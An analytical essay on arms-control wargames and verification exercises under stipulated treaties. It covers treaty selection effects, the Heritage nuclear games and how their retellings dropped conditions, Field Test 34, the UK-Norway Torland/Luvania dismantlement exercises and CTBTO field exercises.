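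The second session opens with negotiation over a common agenda. The instructions make this very difficult because they require the Americans to keep missile defence out of the talks and the Russians and Chinese to get it in. Near the middle of the session, the instructor calls a recess and then announces that the capitals have agreed on an agenda.

A negotiating exercise thus contains a stipulated agreement, on the point where the instructions made agreement least likely. The instructor stipulates it for the same reason the umpires of 1960 jumped ahead thirty days. Without the stipulation, the class might never discuss any numbers. Advocates of declared treaties could hardly object, because they also fix whatever comes before the step they want to watch. They disagree with advocates of negotiation about which step that should be.

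An exercise can also start between the two positions. In VeSPoTec's *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament*, fictional states have already committed to disarm, and the scenario creates a regional body to verify their commitments. Players write the body's mandate and negotiate verification measures for each state. Middlebury's *NPT Simulation* covers a 2012 meeting under the NPT and starts from the world as it was. It needed to stipulate almost nothing because the meeting was on the real diplomatic calendar. For a treaty that no government is discussing, designers have to invent the meeting.

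### Training or evidence

A sceptic can reply that these exercises train negotiators and produce no data. Their organisers mostly describe them as teaching. The VCDNP wanted to strengthen states' capacity to think about verification, and the Center valued its afternoon exercise as a learning experience. Bunn grades students on thought and effort, whether or not they reach a deal. Anderson and Price propose a design but do not report running it. They say it draws on a 2021 negotiation exercise by CSIS and Sandia National Laboratories in which they took part.

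The published records also lack detail. Erath says that "several" or "most" participants held a view but gives no numbers, and he reproduces neither the draft treaty nor the teams' instructions. Mayhew and colleagues relay many arguments but seldom say which kind of state made them. They also don't separate the tabletop exercise from the rest of the three-day workshop in their account, so it is hard to distinguish what people said while bargaining in a role from what they said as themselves. Bunn's *Teaching Materials* page lists the Harvard brief but gives no results.

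The objection is weaker as a claim about what such exercises could produce. Before the talks, Harvard's teams had to submit a memorandum on their nuclear forces and another on what they would ask for, offer and threaten, based on an estimate of how their country would fare without a deal. Afterwards, each team had to explain publicly why it had or had not joined an agreement, and every student had to write a reflection. Anyone with those papers could check whether the three teams missed a deal that all would have accepted, a question the Center's account leaves open.

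Bunn also ran two negotiations side by side so that every student would have a good role, and asked the two groups not to consult in detail. Because both groups worked from the same brief, comparing their outcomes gives a rough measure of how much depends on the people involved. The measure is rough partly because each American team chose its own president.

The cables in the National Defense University design could be just as useful. At the end, each delegation reports to its capital what happened, how the others received its proposal and what it thought of theirs. If three cables describe the same meeting differently, a researcher has found the kind of misunderstanding that Bloomfield feared losing when he cut back on acted diplomacy.

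Esberg and Sagan (2012), in *Negotiating Nonproliferation*, make the more modest claim that Stanford's simulations brought out insights that scholarly studies of nonproliferation often neglect. Exercises can do that without a systematic record, since a single game may produce a good hypothesis.

Counting how often players reach a deal is not very informative. Stanford's 18 delegations agreed on a final document in 2024, and the Center's five teams failed to agree in 2026, but their tasks and instructions differed too much for the comparison to mean much. Some designers even plan for deadlock. *Playing Games with Nuclear Bombs*, Berejikian and Berkemeier's description of an NPT simulation for students in Georgia, has a section titled "Designing Failure".

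An experimental wargame that varied a single instruction would be more informative. Anderson and Price suggest a suitable instruction for classroom use, which orders a delegation to press for an interim agreement and allows it to offer a concession. If several classes played with that order and several without it, comparing the results would show how much one order from the capital can change a negotiation.

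## The case that a declared agreement misleads

The five student teams in Washington ended their afternoon without a treaty, and real governments often fail to reach one too. A state that can't accept the terms stays out, so the parties to any real treaty are a selected group. A designer who declares a treaty in force skips this selection and may bind two states that would never have signed. Sceptics conclude that the players' later behaviour is a poor guide to how real parties would act.

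### Treaties attract states that would keep them

Political scientists have argued about this selection since the 1990s. Some scholars had inferred that enforcement matters little, because states generally keep their treaties even though nobody does much to punish violations. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered with a story about a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has not, and counts equally few mistakes in both. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise prefer to sign treaties they can keep, so a good compliance record may not show that enforcement is unimportant.

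Downs and his co-authors therefore judge a treaty by its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure the SALT agreements of the 1970s were shallow. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much deeper, and its parties broke it more than any other arms control agreement. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

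START is a harder case for this argument because it cut arsenals deeply and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system collapsed at about the same time, so nobody knows how many missiles Moscow would have kept without the treaty. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument difficult to refute. Designers mostly declare deep treaties, since they don't need a game to learn how states behave under a limit those states would observe anyway. The good record of real treaties is therefore a poor guide to how a declared one would fare.

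The best data on selection come from outside arms control. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept its Article VIII, which bans restrictions on payments for trade and similar transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But much of the drop in restrictions came before signature. In roughly the four years before states signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent.

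von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. After adjusting for unmeasured traits that lead states to sign, such as a government's commitment to open markets, she attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the apparent treaty effect to selection. What remained was a 13-point effect in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing later. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because joining costs enough effort to keep out states that don't intend to comply.

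Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that has ratified has staked its reputation, so it will try harder than an uncommitted government when compliance becomes burdensome. The treaty may also cause some of the good behaviour before signature, if governments are preparing to join. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without selection and found that selection lowered the first-year effect only from about 14 points to 10, so most of the gap between the two studies came from other modelling choices. They also compared signatories with similar non-signatories and got effects close to the original estimate.

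They probably have the stronger statistical argument, but they accept that only governments expecting to comply should normally sign, which is the point that matters for games.

An invented example shows how this affects a declared treaty. Of 100 pairs of rival states, 20 would sign a compute limit if somebody drafted one, and 90 per cent of those 20 would keep it. If the other 80 pairs were somehow bound by the same limit, 30 per cent would keep it. A designer declares the limit in force for all 100 pairs, and the players behave exactly as the real governments would.

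| | The 20 pairs that would sign | The 80 pairs that would not | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit when bound by it | 18 (90%) | 24 (30%) | 42 (42%) |
| Stay below it without any treaty | 15 (75%) | 16 (20%) | 31 (31%) |

The games yield 42 per cent compliance, which is less than half the rate among pairs that would sign the agreement and well above the rate among pairs that would not.

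The bottom row adds an assumption about what the same pairs would do with no treaty. Under that assumption, the treaty raises compliance among real signatories by 15 points, from 75 to 90 per cent. Comparing them with real non-signatories, who comply 20 per cent of the time, would wrongly suggest an effect of 70 points. Across all 100 pairs, declaring the treaty raises compliance by 11 points, from 31 to 42 per cent.

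Those 11 points also suggest a reply. Von Stein regretted that researchers can't create a group of states that have the traits of non-signatories but sign anyway. A designer can easily create such a group in a game or simulation. If the question is how a limit would affect rivals in general, including those who would refuse it, 11 points is the right answer, and no record of real treaties can provide it.

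Sponsors usually ask instead about two particular states, so the designer has to decide which group that pair belongs to and write the reasons into the backstory. Players may not follow it. Those in MIT's games tended to fall back on their assumptions about the present, and a team playing Beijing under a declared treaty could easily switch from acting like a willing party to acting like a holdout within a day.

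### Compliance without cost

In the example, players behaved exactly as their governments would, but real players have less reason to. To keep a limit, a government may have to idle a laboratory, overrule its generals and defend foreign inspectors before a hostile legislature, while a player only has to announce that the limit is being kept. These domestic burdens are part of how treaties bind. According to Simmons and Hopkins, a government has to assemble political support to ratify a treaty and damages its reputation if it reneges. Players under a declared agreement never had to assemble support, and they don't risk their reputations by breaking the agreement.

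Stipulating an agreement in a game is likely to produce too much compliance, but players also lose little by cheating, which is likely to produce too little. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator who doesn't also fear consequences that outweigh the gains. He considered world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. A two-day exercise has room for protests and perhaps sanctions, but rearmament takes years.

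Downs and colleagues worked out how much punishment it takes to deter cheating on a treaty, using a model of two states that would each set tariffs of 100 per cent if left alone. A treaty cuts the tariffs, and a state that cheats gains briefly, then loses while the other side retaliates. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a cut of much more than 37 per cent. In a crisis game with four moves, like Bloomfield's, nobody can threaten a long punishment, and a violation on the last move goes unpunished.

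Cheater's Risk, an online game released in 2010 by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, unintentionally illustrates the problem. The user plays a government that tries to build a bomb in secret in a world that has abolished nuclear weapons. In Arms Control Wonk's *Cheater's Risk* (2010), a blogger describes steering the United Arab Emirates to a small arsenal by a route with a 46 per cent chance of success. When the game then displayed a lecture on giving the weapons up, the blogger replied, "From my cold dead hands". The reply was a joke, but a ruler who had to worry about sanctions might have listened to the lecture.

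Players also tend to be overconfident, which makes them more aggressive, according to research reviewed by Regnier in *Preparing for War*. That suggests games contain too much cheating, but nobody has compared the size of the two errors, so a sceptic can't say whether a compliance rate from a game is too high or too low.

Designers can reduce both errors. They can write domestic opponents into the players' instructions, as the Center did when it told its American team what Congress and the technology companies would demand. They can also run the game over several simulated years and keep the final move secret. Real violators sometimes go unpunished. The United States missed most of Japan's breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about or suspected. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) found governments still struggling with the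 problem that Iklé had raised half a century earlier. A game in which a cheat goes unpunished may therefore be realistic, but the control team should choose that outcome deliberately.

The argument most weakens findings about compliance rates. It has much less effect on findings about which clause the teams argued over, because a badly written inspection clause causes trouble whether or not the players answer to voters.

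### Terms that come to look normal

In the game about Alvia and Berland, either state could demand an inspection within ten days. The designer made up that limit without any negotiation, yet after two days of play everyone in the room would have argued about whether an inspection came on day nine or day eleven. A sponsor who read the report might well conclude that ten days was a workable standard. In the real test-ban talks, the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections.

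The best-documented example of a game shaping opinion this way involves an invasion, not a treaty. In 2014 and 2015, RAND ran a board game in which Russia attacked the Baltic states, and concluded that they could fall within 36 hours. In 2016 NATO decided to station four battlegroups in the Baltic states and Poland. Regnier argues that the game helped make military deployment look like the only sensible policy. Its storyline came from fears already circulating among security experts, its design made preparing for war the only way to address the problem, and its supporters presented its findings as though they had scientific authority. Some analysts doubted that Russia would try to seize the Baltics, but the game began with the attack, so players had no occasion to discuss those doubts.

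The same could happen with an agreement. A scenario that opens with a compute limit already two years old leaves out the doubts of people who think such a limit can't be achieved, and a think tank that favours a limit may be reluctant to raise them.

Regnier's evidence supports only part of this argument. She did not measure what players believed, and she acknowledges that a direct influence on NATO's decision is hard to establish. Russia's annexation of Crimea was itself a strong reason for the alliance to reinforce its eastern members. The survey of MIT's former players measured beliefs but was too small to settle the matter.

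Defenders can also say that existing arrangements already benefit from being familiar. People find it easy to imagine a world without compute limits because they live in one. A game that makes a limit equally easy to imagine corrects that imbalance, provided nobody assumes a treaty can be signed just because they can picture it. Sponsors are more likely than players to make that mistake, since players heard the control team introduce the treaty as an assumption.

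### A conclusion written into the premise

A designer can also fix the premise so that only one result is likely. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, can be accused of this in three nuclear games it ran between 24 July and 19 November 2009. Heritage used the games the next year to argue against New START, which the Senate was then considering. *What Nuclear Gaming Tells Us About New START* (Spring and Brookes, 2010) describes games with seven players, who represented countries similar to the United States, Russia, Israel, Iran and three others in the region. Players could arm themselves with nuclear weapons or missile defences, and could negotiate. The American player followed a different policy in each game.

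| American policy | What the other players did | How the game ended |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament: fewer weapons, forces off alert and open to view, no missile defences for anyone | None followed the example, and some American partners turned to Russia | Nuclear war involving several countries, including the United States |
| Cold War deterrence: a large arsenal without missile defences | They tried to match their rivals' arsenals or looked for allies | An arms race |
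| "Protect and defend": modern nuclear forces plus missile defences for the United States and its allies | They accepted cuts in offensive weapons | Smaller arsenals, with no war |

Spring and Brookes concluded that disarming without missile defences in a world of many nuclear powers increases instability, and that New START would probably fail to protect the United States.

None of the three games included New START. They stipulated a national policy, where other games stipulate a treaty. The policy in the disarmament game was far more drastic than New START, because the American player cut its arsenal alone and renounced missile defence altogether. New START set the same ceilings for Russia and the United States, and it allowed both to build missile defences as long as they did not convert missile launchers to hold interceptors. The war in the disarmament game might count against unilateral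 disarmament, but it has very little bearing on a reciprocal treaty.

Heritage also played each policy only once. If all three policies had carried the same one-in-three risk of war, three games would produce exactly one war 44 per cent of the time, and about 15 per cent of the time they would produce a single war in the disarmament game, as happened here. The result is therefore weak evidence that the policies differ. The games also ran in sequence, so anyone who played in more than one had gained practice by the last.

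One play can still show that an outcome is possible. In this one, with seven experts in a room, other countries did not always follow the American example, which might happen because nervous allies look for a new protector. These are good hypotheses, but a single play can't show how often they would hold.

Heritage had built the game for an earlier series in 2004 and 2005. Under the rules used then, according to Spring (2008) in *Nuclear Games*, a game manager could disallow a move that was inconsistent with the player's assigned character or "disruptive to the testing of the hypothesis". The hypothesis was that missile defences do not cause instability. The Heritage Foundation's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technical Studies Series Study 4* lists Spring as manager and mostly Heritage staff as players. The 2009 games used a later version of the tool, whose rules may have differed.

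That earlier series also shows how much a game's conclusions can depend on the interpreter. It had four plays, one for each arrangement of missile defences. In the second, only the player representing the United States had defences, and a shooting war killed every other player and seriously wounded the American one. Spring found no sign that the defences had prompted the war, and blamed miscalculation by an opposing alliance. In the two plays where the American player could share defences with others, nobody fired, and Spring gave the defences part of the credit. He may have been right each time, but with only one play per arrangement, the results could not have proved him wrong.

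The rules of the 2009 games made missile defence imperfect but effective enough for players to trade weapons for it. The main dispute was whether real defences would be worth such a trade. In *Keep Your Rosaries Off My Deterrence*, a reply to an article that Spring co-wrote, Reif (2010) argued that nobody had the technology to stop a large number of long-range missiles equipped with decoys, and that an adversary could build more missiles. Someone who agreed with Reif would have written a different rule, and the games might have ended differently.

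More plays would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't make the premise more reliable. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) draws on a US-China game that CSIS and MIT ran 15 times to argue that the United States doesn't need a larger arsenal. Fifteen plays are much better than one, but an outcome with an 18 per cent chance in each play would still be absent from all fifteen about one time in twenty.

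Heritage has since gone much further. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) had an AI model simulate a war over Taiwan 100 times for each of several nuclear postures. American victories rose from 21 per cent of runs to 35 per cent when the United States had more short-range nuclear weapons in the region, a gap probably too large to be due to chance. But one model played both sides, and its instructions included the theory that the simulations were meant to support. Repeating the simulation 100 times measures precisely how the model applies that theory, but it can't show whether Chinese leaders would behave as the theory assumes.

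Supporters of disarmament do this as well. In Cheater's Risk, the designers stipulated a worldwide ban and set the odds of detection on each route to a bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Non-Proliferation and… Video Games?* (2010) quotes Stimson's description of the game as part of a project to advance debate on negotiated disarmament as a practical option. Ploughshares' *Cheaters Risk* introduces the game by saying that breaking out without getting caught would be difficult. The blogger's 46 per cent was close to even odds and can be read either way, but it depended on the detection odds Stimson had set.

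A defender of the Heritage games can point out that Spring and Brookes stated the American policy in each one, and that Spring had earlier published the manager's power to disallow moves. Critics can find the flaws only because Heritage described what it did. Fixing the policy was also legitimate, since the games were meant to show what would follow from it, but the problem is that Heritage then applied the result to a treaty that none of the games had included.

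### Whether readers keep the condition in mind

The best reply to all these arguments is that a conditional finding misleads only when someone reports it without its conditions. A report is accurate if it says that teams asked for inspections first, under a declared limit, with no legislature to satisfy, in a game that lasted only days. But this reply works only if readers remember those conditions.

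The Heritage games offer a small test, because several writers retold the result within about sixteen months. *Defense Games and Arms Races* (Holmes, 2009), the earliest retelling, is a newspaper column by a Heritage vice president, published two weeks after the series began. Holmes made clear that the American restraint was unilateral. He reported that three of the seven players put their forces on alert when the United States took its own off alert, and that four concealed their forces when it became more open. He first drew the modest conclusion that simple ideas about arms races can be wrong. He then wrote that other nuclear powers are "far more likely" to behave responsibly when they think America is serious about defence, a claim about frequency that one game could not support.

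Spring and Brookes set out all three policies a year later, but called the results "clear". Carafano, another Heritage analyst, wrote in his column *‘New START’ leads to bad end* that the game ended with fewer nuclear weapons because the players had used so many of them. He presented this as the likely result of President Obama's policy and called New START the gateway to it. By the Senate's session at the end of 2010, The Daily Signal, Heritage's news site, was citing the exercise as "practical experience". Its post left out how many games there had been, and that the American player in the game that ended in war was following a set policy.

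Writers gradually dropped the condition as they retold the story, starting with one who was trying to defeat a treaty. All four texts come from one institution with a position to defend, so they are better evidence of how advocates treat such a condition than of how readers do. But scholars have dropped conditions too, as they did when describing Brody's simulation of nuclear proliferation.

In the dispute over Article VIII, Simmons and Hopkins could rerun von Stein's model without one assumption and see how much of the result depended on it. Readers of a wargame report can't replay the game, so they must rely on the report's description of its premises. Nobody seems to have tested how well readers remember those premises, though a test would be simple. Researchers could give half of a group a report with the stipulation in its headline and the other half the same report with the stipulation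 in an appendix, then ask everyone a month later what the game had found.

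## What inspection exercises under fictional treaties have shown

Organisers of an inspection exercise can hide something and see what the inspectors find, whereas nobody can check whether a real president would have backed down as a simulated one did. Inspection exercises also have the longest record of any use of fictional treaties, so if a fictional treaty can teach anyone how a real one would work, these exercises should provide evidence of it.

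### Field Test 34

In 1963 the US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) set up Project Cloud Gap to test whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the project culminated in Field Test 34, a 1967 rehearsal of how one superpower might watch the other take its nuclear weapons apart.

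The test was based on a 1965 American offer at the United Nations to destroy nuclear weapons and transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would do the same with 40,000. Moscow had turned down earlier versions of the offer, but the test was run as if it had accepted this one. American officers played the Soviet inspectors.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a test at four Atomic Energy Commission plants. The organisers mixed 32 fakes with 40 real weapons that were already due for retirement. The 26 inspectors had ten days' training and worked mostly in teams of two or four. Each team had one of four levels of access and had to say whether each item was a real weapon.

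| Access to the weapon | Share of calls that were right | Classified items exposed during the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the outside, measure and weigh | 48% | 34 |
| Also look through open access doors and use a Geiger counter | 68% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and use more precise radiation detectors | 75% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 80% | 112 |

*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reproduces these percentages from the final report, although ACDA's own summary gives 49 and 81 percent for the lowest and highest levels. The counts of classified items include some duplicates, because inspectors could learn the same secret at two plants.

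Calling every weapon real would have been right 56 per cent of the time, since 40 of the 72 weapons were real, assuming that teams judged each weapon equally often. Teams that could examine only the outside of the weapons did worse than that. The organisers had told inspectors to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubt, and concluded afterwards that some of those who called real weapons fake had been guessing.

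The highest score depends on how hard the fakes were to detect. The organisers expected inspectors to catch three of the four kinds at successively higher levels of access and never to catch the fourth. The general rise in scores with access is more reliable than any single figure, but it was uneven. Teams of four were right 89 per cent of the time at the third level and only 78 per cent when they also had X-rays.

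X-rays also exposed more classified information than any other step in the test. When inspectors examined the weapons themselves, the first three levels of access exposed two, four and six classified items. The X-ray plates raised this to 58 and improved accuracy by five points. After the test, the organisers asked weapons experts to score how much the new information at each level would be worth to a foreign country. The average was 27 for the third level, 97 for the X-rays and 445 for watching the entire disassembly, which no team had been allowed to do. ACDA concluded that inspectors would need that complete access to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

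These figures probably overstate what a careful host would lose, because the organisers left the secrets unconcealed in order to count them. On the other hand, the inspectors, who weren't specialists in the classified information in front of them, noticed only 56 per cent of it. A Soviet team would presumably have included some specialists.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants and guarded the secrets, had never thought the test worth running. *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an internal memorandum its staff wrote the month after the test ended, gives two reasons. The staff had expected few surprises and felt that they had been right. Inspectors with X-rays still confused real weapons with fakes, and the staff could think of no sure way to tell them apart except by firing them. They also argued that the test had addressed the wrong question, because the U.S. government had already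 decided that it would not matter whether the weapons were real, provided that the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium went to peaceful uses.

The second reason would be a serious objection to any rehearsal, since a precise answer about a clause that nobody needs has little value. But the United States had added weapons destruction to its offer because Moscow complained that the earlier offers were not disarmament. A demonstration that convinced nobody would hardly have answered that complaint.

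The test also covered the clause that the staff did care about. Inspectors took part in 504 laboratory operations on uranium and plutonium samples, and their hosts rigged 187 of these. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes. A final team of three professional scientists caught none of the 12 rigged operations it faced. ACDA therefore recommended that inspectors analyse the material in a laboratory they control completely, and the kind of treaty the staff had in mind would need to specify this.

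ACDA nevertheless called a 4 per cent detection rate a substantial risk for a cheating state. Cliff and his co-authors point out that, at that rate, inspectors would have about a 56 per cent chance of catching a state that cheated 20 times. That calculation assumes each attempt is independent, but the hosts got better at cheating as the test went on.

### Torland and Luvania

Forty years later, in 2007, Britain and Norway began working on a harder version of the problem, in which a country without nuclear weapons checks that a nuclear-armed state has dismantled some of its own. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build a bomb, so the inspectors can't have the complete access that ACDA thought necessary. VERTIC, a London organisation that promotes verification, was the independent observer. Cliff and his co-authors wrote their history for VERTIC, so they are well informed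 about this project but not detached from it.

The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), a working paper for that year's NPT review conference, sets out the premise of the two governments' exercise. A treaty binds the Kingdom of Torland, which has nuclear weapons, and the Republic of Luvania, which has none. Torland declares that it will dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invites Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. British specialists played the Luvanian inspectors and Norwegians played the hosts, at a Norwegian site made to look like a weapons laboratory. Reversing the countries' real roles reduced the risk of revealing a British secret. A source of cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope used in industry and medicine, stood in for the plutonium.

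Nobody drafted the treaty, which the planners called the Portland Pact. They wrote Torland's declaration, a procedure setting out each side's basic rights, and histories of both countries. The players negotiated the details in a monitoring agreement under the stipulated treaty during a first visit in December 2008, and carried it out during a second in June 2009.

The players' agreement lacked detail in several places, and the schedule left no room for another round of talks. The planners asked the British players what was missing and supplied the answers as the minutes of a fictional workshop. Many British players admitted that they had not read the minutes, and some Norwegians found it hard to absorb a document they had not helped write. These players were professionals preparing for an exercise about rules, so less committed players would probably miss even more of a treaty that a control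 team gave them.

On site, the hosts practised managed access, the procedures by which a state lets outsiders into a secret facility while protecting its secrets. Inspectors handed over their phones and watches and couldn't bring in tissues, although several had severe colds. They acted out changing clothes and took notes on numbered pads, which the hosts checked afterwards.

The exercise ran into problems that nobody had written into the scenario. Torland's staff were supposed to take every measurement, but the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, and a misunderstanding left the measuring to the inspectors. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. An employee who had not heard about the exercise pulled on a sealed door.

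The inspectors checked what was in the containers with an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or a red light. It confirms something about the object without revealing its design, which is the kind of answer the players at the Vienna workshop wanted about weapons material.

The inspectors called Torland's cooperation exemplary. They reported high confidence that they had maintained unbroken custody of the item Torland had declared to be an Odin throughout the process. They could not say that it was an Odin. The green light indicated only cobalt, and the two governments acknowledged that no measure in the exercise could have confirmed the item's identity. Specialists call this the initialisation problem, because even perfect custody proves little if the host supplied the wrong object at the start.

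Torland never cheated in the Norwegian exercise, so the planners learned how confident the inspectors felt but not whether the inspection methods would have detected cheating. In Field Test 34, by contrast, the planners knew which weapons were fake and could check the inspectors' judgments against the truth.

### A host who puts security first

The planners told both teams before the first two rounds that the process was collaborative. For the third, in December 2010, they kept the documents but changed the host. *The United Kingdom*, a follow-up paper from the UK-Norway Initiative with the same short title, explains that the earlier rounds had tested security only lightly because the Norwegian site was not a high-security one. In the third round, Torland's team was to treat security as its first priority, have little experience of inspections, and respond to requests without volunteering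 anything. The teams spent one day negotiating and one day on the visit, and argued over nearly every practical question.

- **Maps.** The inspectors wanted plans of the buildings so that they could look for routes by which somebody might remove material. Torland regarded the layout as part of its defences and released nothing. It also refused to allow satellite positioning on the site, even by its own staff.
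- **Measurements.** The inspectors asked to count all ten Odins, measure background radiation and learn how the container was built. Torland would not describe the container and feared that the background readings might reveal something about its operations.
- **Timing.** Torland allowed two visits of at most 75 minutes, with four inspectors on each. It cited safety rules for explosives and radiation, which were part of the reason, but short visits by small groups were also easier to control.
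- **"The facility".** The inspectors took this to mean the room with the container in it. Torland meant the whole building, including the area where visitors put on protective clothing, so changing used up much of the inspectors' time.

The teams had also misunderstood each other about the building's purpose, and the inspectors thought it was a long-term store. Luvania's inspectors entered the building, saw the container and met their formal objectives, but they had little confidence in the result. They could not work out where material might be diverted or how the building fitted into the rest of the dismantling. Rules for inspecting data centres, which some proposals for compute limits would require, will also have to define "the facility".

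Torland did this even though its instructions were still to show that it was keeping the treaty. McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024) write in *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification* that even a state committed to compliance will probably want to disclose as little as possible. In the invented game about Alvia and Berland, Alvia's team would very likely see a refusal to hand over floor plans as a sign of guilt.

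### Almost a natural experiment

The three rounds come close to a natural experiment, a comparison in which circumstances change one condition and leave the others alone. The fictional treaty, the two countries, the ten bombs and the documents stayed the same, but the host's attitude changed and the inspectors' confidence fell from high to low. This suggests that the terms of an agreement do not by themselves determine how inspections go. If a scenario writer specifies only that "an inspection regime is in force", players could reasonably imagine either version of Torland.

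Unfortunately, several other things also changed in the third round. It took place in Britain, in a low-security building at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads. The hosts were now the establishment's own staff and Ministry of Defence officials, who protect real nuclear secrets for a living and so may be guarded whatever their instructions. The Norwegians, some of whom had been hosts before, became the inspectors.

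The inspectors' task was different too. In June 2009 they followed a mock bomb through the whole process over several days, having already visited the site once. In 2010 they made a first visit to a single building, which would leave any team less certain. The 2010 visit is most fairly compared with the first visit in December 2008, but the finding of high confidence comes from the inspectors' report on the June 2009 visit.

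The planners had also made the host secretive, inexperienced and passive all at once, so nobody can say which of these new traits lowered confidence most. They had warned the players that this round would be different. They designed it to make security as intrusive as possible and expected the confrontation that followed. The low confidence was therefore partly a result of the exercise's design, just as design partly determined the results of some games that sceptics criticise.

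The unplanned parts provide the better evidence. The planners did not instruct the teams to disagree about the word "facility". Friendlier teams had used the same documents in two earlier rounds and, with the planners' help, had worked around whatever was missing. It became clear how much the text had left out only when a host gave nothing away. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments concluded that a cooperative host helps greatly, but that only agreed and unambiguous procedures protect an inspection if one side's behaviour changes.

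Some of the trouble came from the scenario, though. The two governments also found that inspectors struggled to decide what they needed to see because the planners had told them too little about the rest of Torland's nuclear complex. Real inspectors would have months of exchanged data. The inspectors in the exercise could not tell Torland's secrecy from the planners' omissions, and the published accounts don't fully separate the two.

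King's College London and the two governments then designed exercises that could separate such causes, and ran six between 2013 and 2015 with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The students received much more detail about the treaty and their rights under it than the professionals had, which reduced confusion about the scenario. The organisers controlled the technical information inspectors received and the human factors that might lead them to trust their hosts, and collected the students' judgements during play.

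*Trust and the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Elbahtimy, Bowen and Moran, 2017) presents findings from two years of research at King's College on trust and confidence in verification. The researchers treated confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a belief about the other side's intentions. A government may therefore trust a partner completely and still have no means of noticing if it starts to cheat. The six exercises used students, so they can't settle how experienced inspectors would behave, but they deliberately varied factors that had varied only by accident in earlier rounds.

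### Later rehearsals

Several inspectors in Norway had complained that they took custody of the bomb too late to know what it was. Cliff and his co-authors suggest starting as early as possible, perhaps when soldiers remove the warhead from its missile or aircraft. In 2017 Britain and Norway, joined by Sweden and the United States, rehearsed monitoring nuclear weapons while they are still in military hands, in an exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a British air force base.

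France and Germany's Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercises (NuDiVe), held in 2019 and 2022, had an international team monitor the dismantling of a mock warhead at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. The inspectors could not watch the dismantling, so they had to control what entered and left the area. NuDiVe was part of the work of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes as a coalition of 25 countries. Running the exercise twice let the organisers revise their procedures and try them again. An international team is also useful because officials at a 2011 workshop held by Britain and Norway had warned that players from other cultures and backgrounds might produce different results.

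The CTBTO's field exercises, which assume that the test-ban treaty is in force, are the largest of these exercises. The organisation held a full-scale exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008, in addition to those in Jordan and Namibia. The organisers in Namibia planted the evidence, so they can compare the inspectors' findings with what was there, as the organisers of Field Test 34 could.

These exercises assume much less than the others because governments negotiated the treaty text in the 1990s. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and the team to 40 inspectors at a time. It gives the host managed-access rights, including the right to close off sensitive areas of up to four square kilometres each. When a host refuses entry to a hillside, both teams can check whether the treaty allows this, whereas Torland and Luvania had no treaty text to consult.

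A real inspection could begin only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council voted for it. A field exercise has to assume this approval, because organisers would not ship tonnes of equipment to a desert if a vote could then cancel the inspection.

### Inspections that work and treaties that states sign

Whether these findings apply outside an exercise depends on how much each relies on the treaty. Seals come off a painted wall whether or not Torland wants to disarm, and an X-ray plate reveals a weapon's design with or without a treaty. There is little reason to doubt findings like these, which are about objects and procedures, though engineers might have been able to work them out at a desk. Cliff and his co-authors grant that paper studies are cheap and can be valuable, but say that they can't reproduce the confusion, frustration and nervousness of an inspection.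 The argument about "the facility" supports this view, because planners from both countries had worked with those documents for two years without removing the ambiguity.

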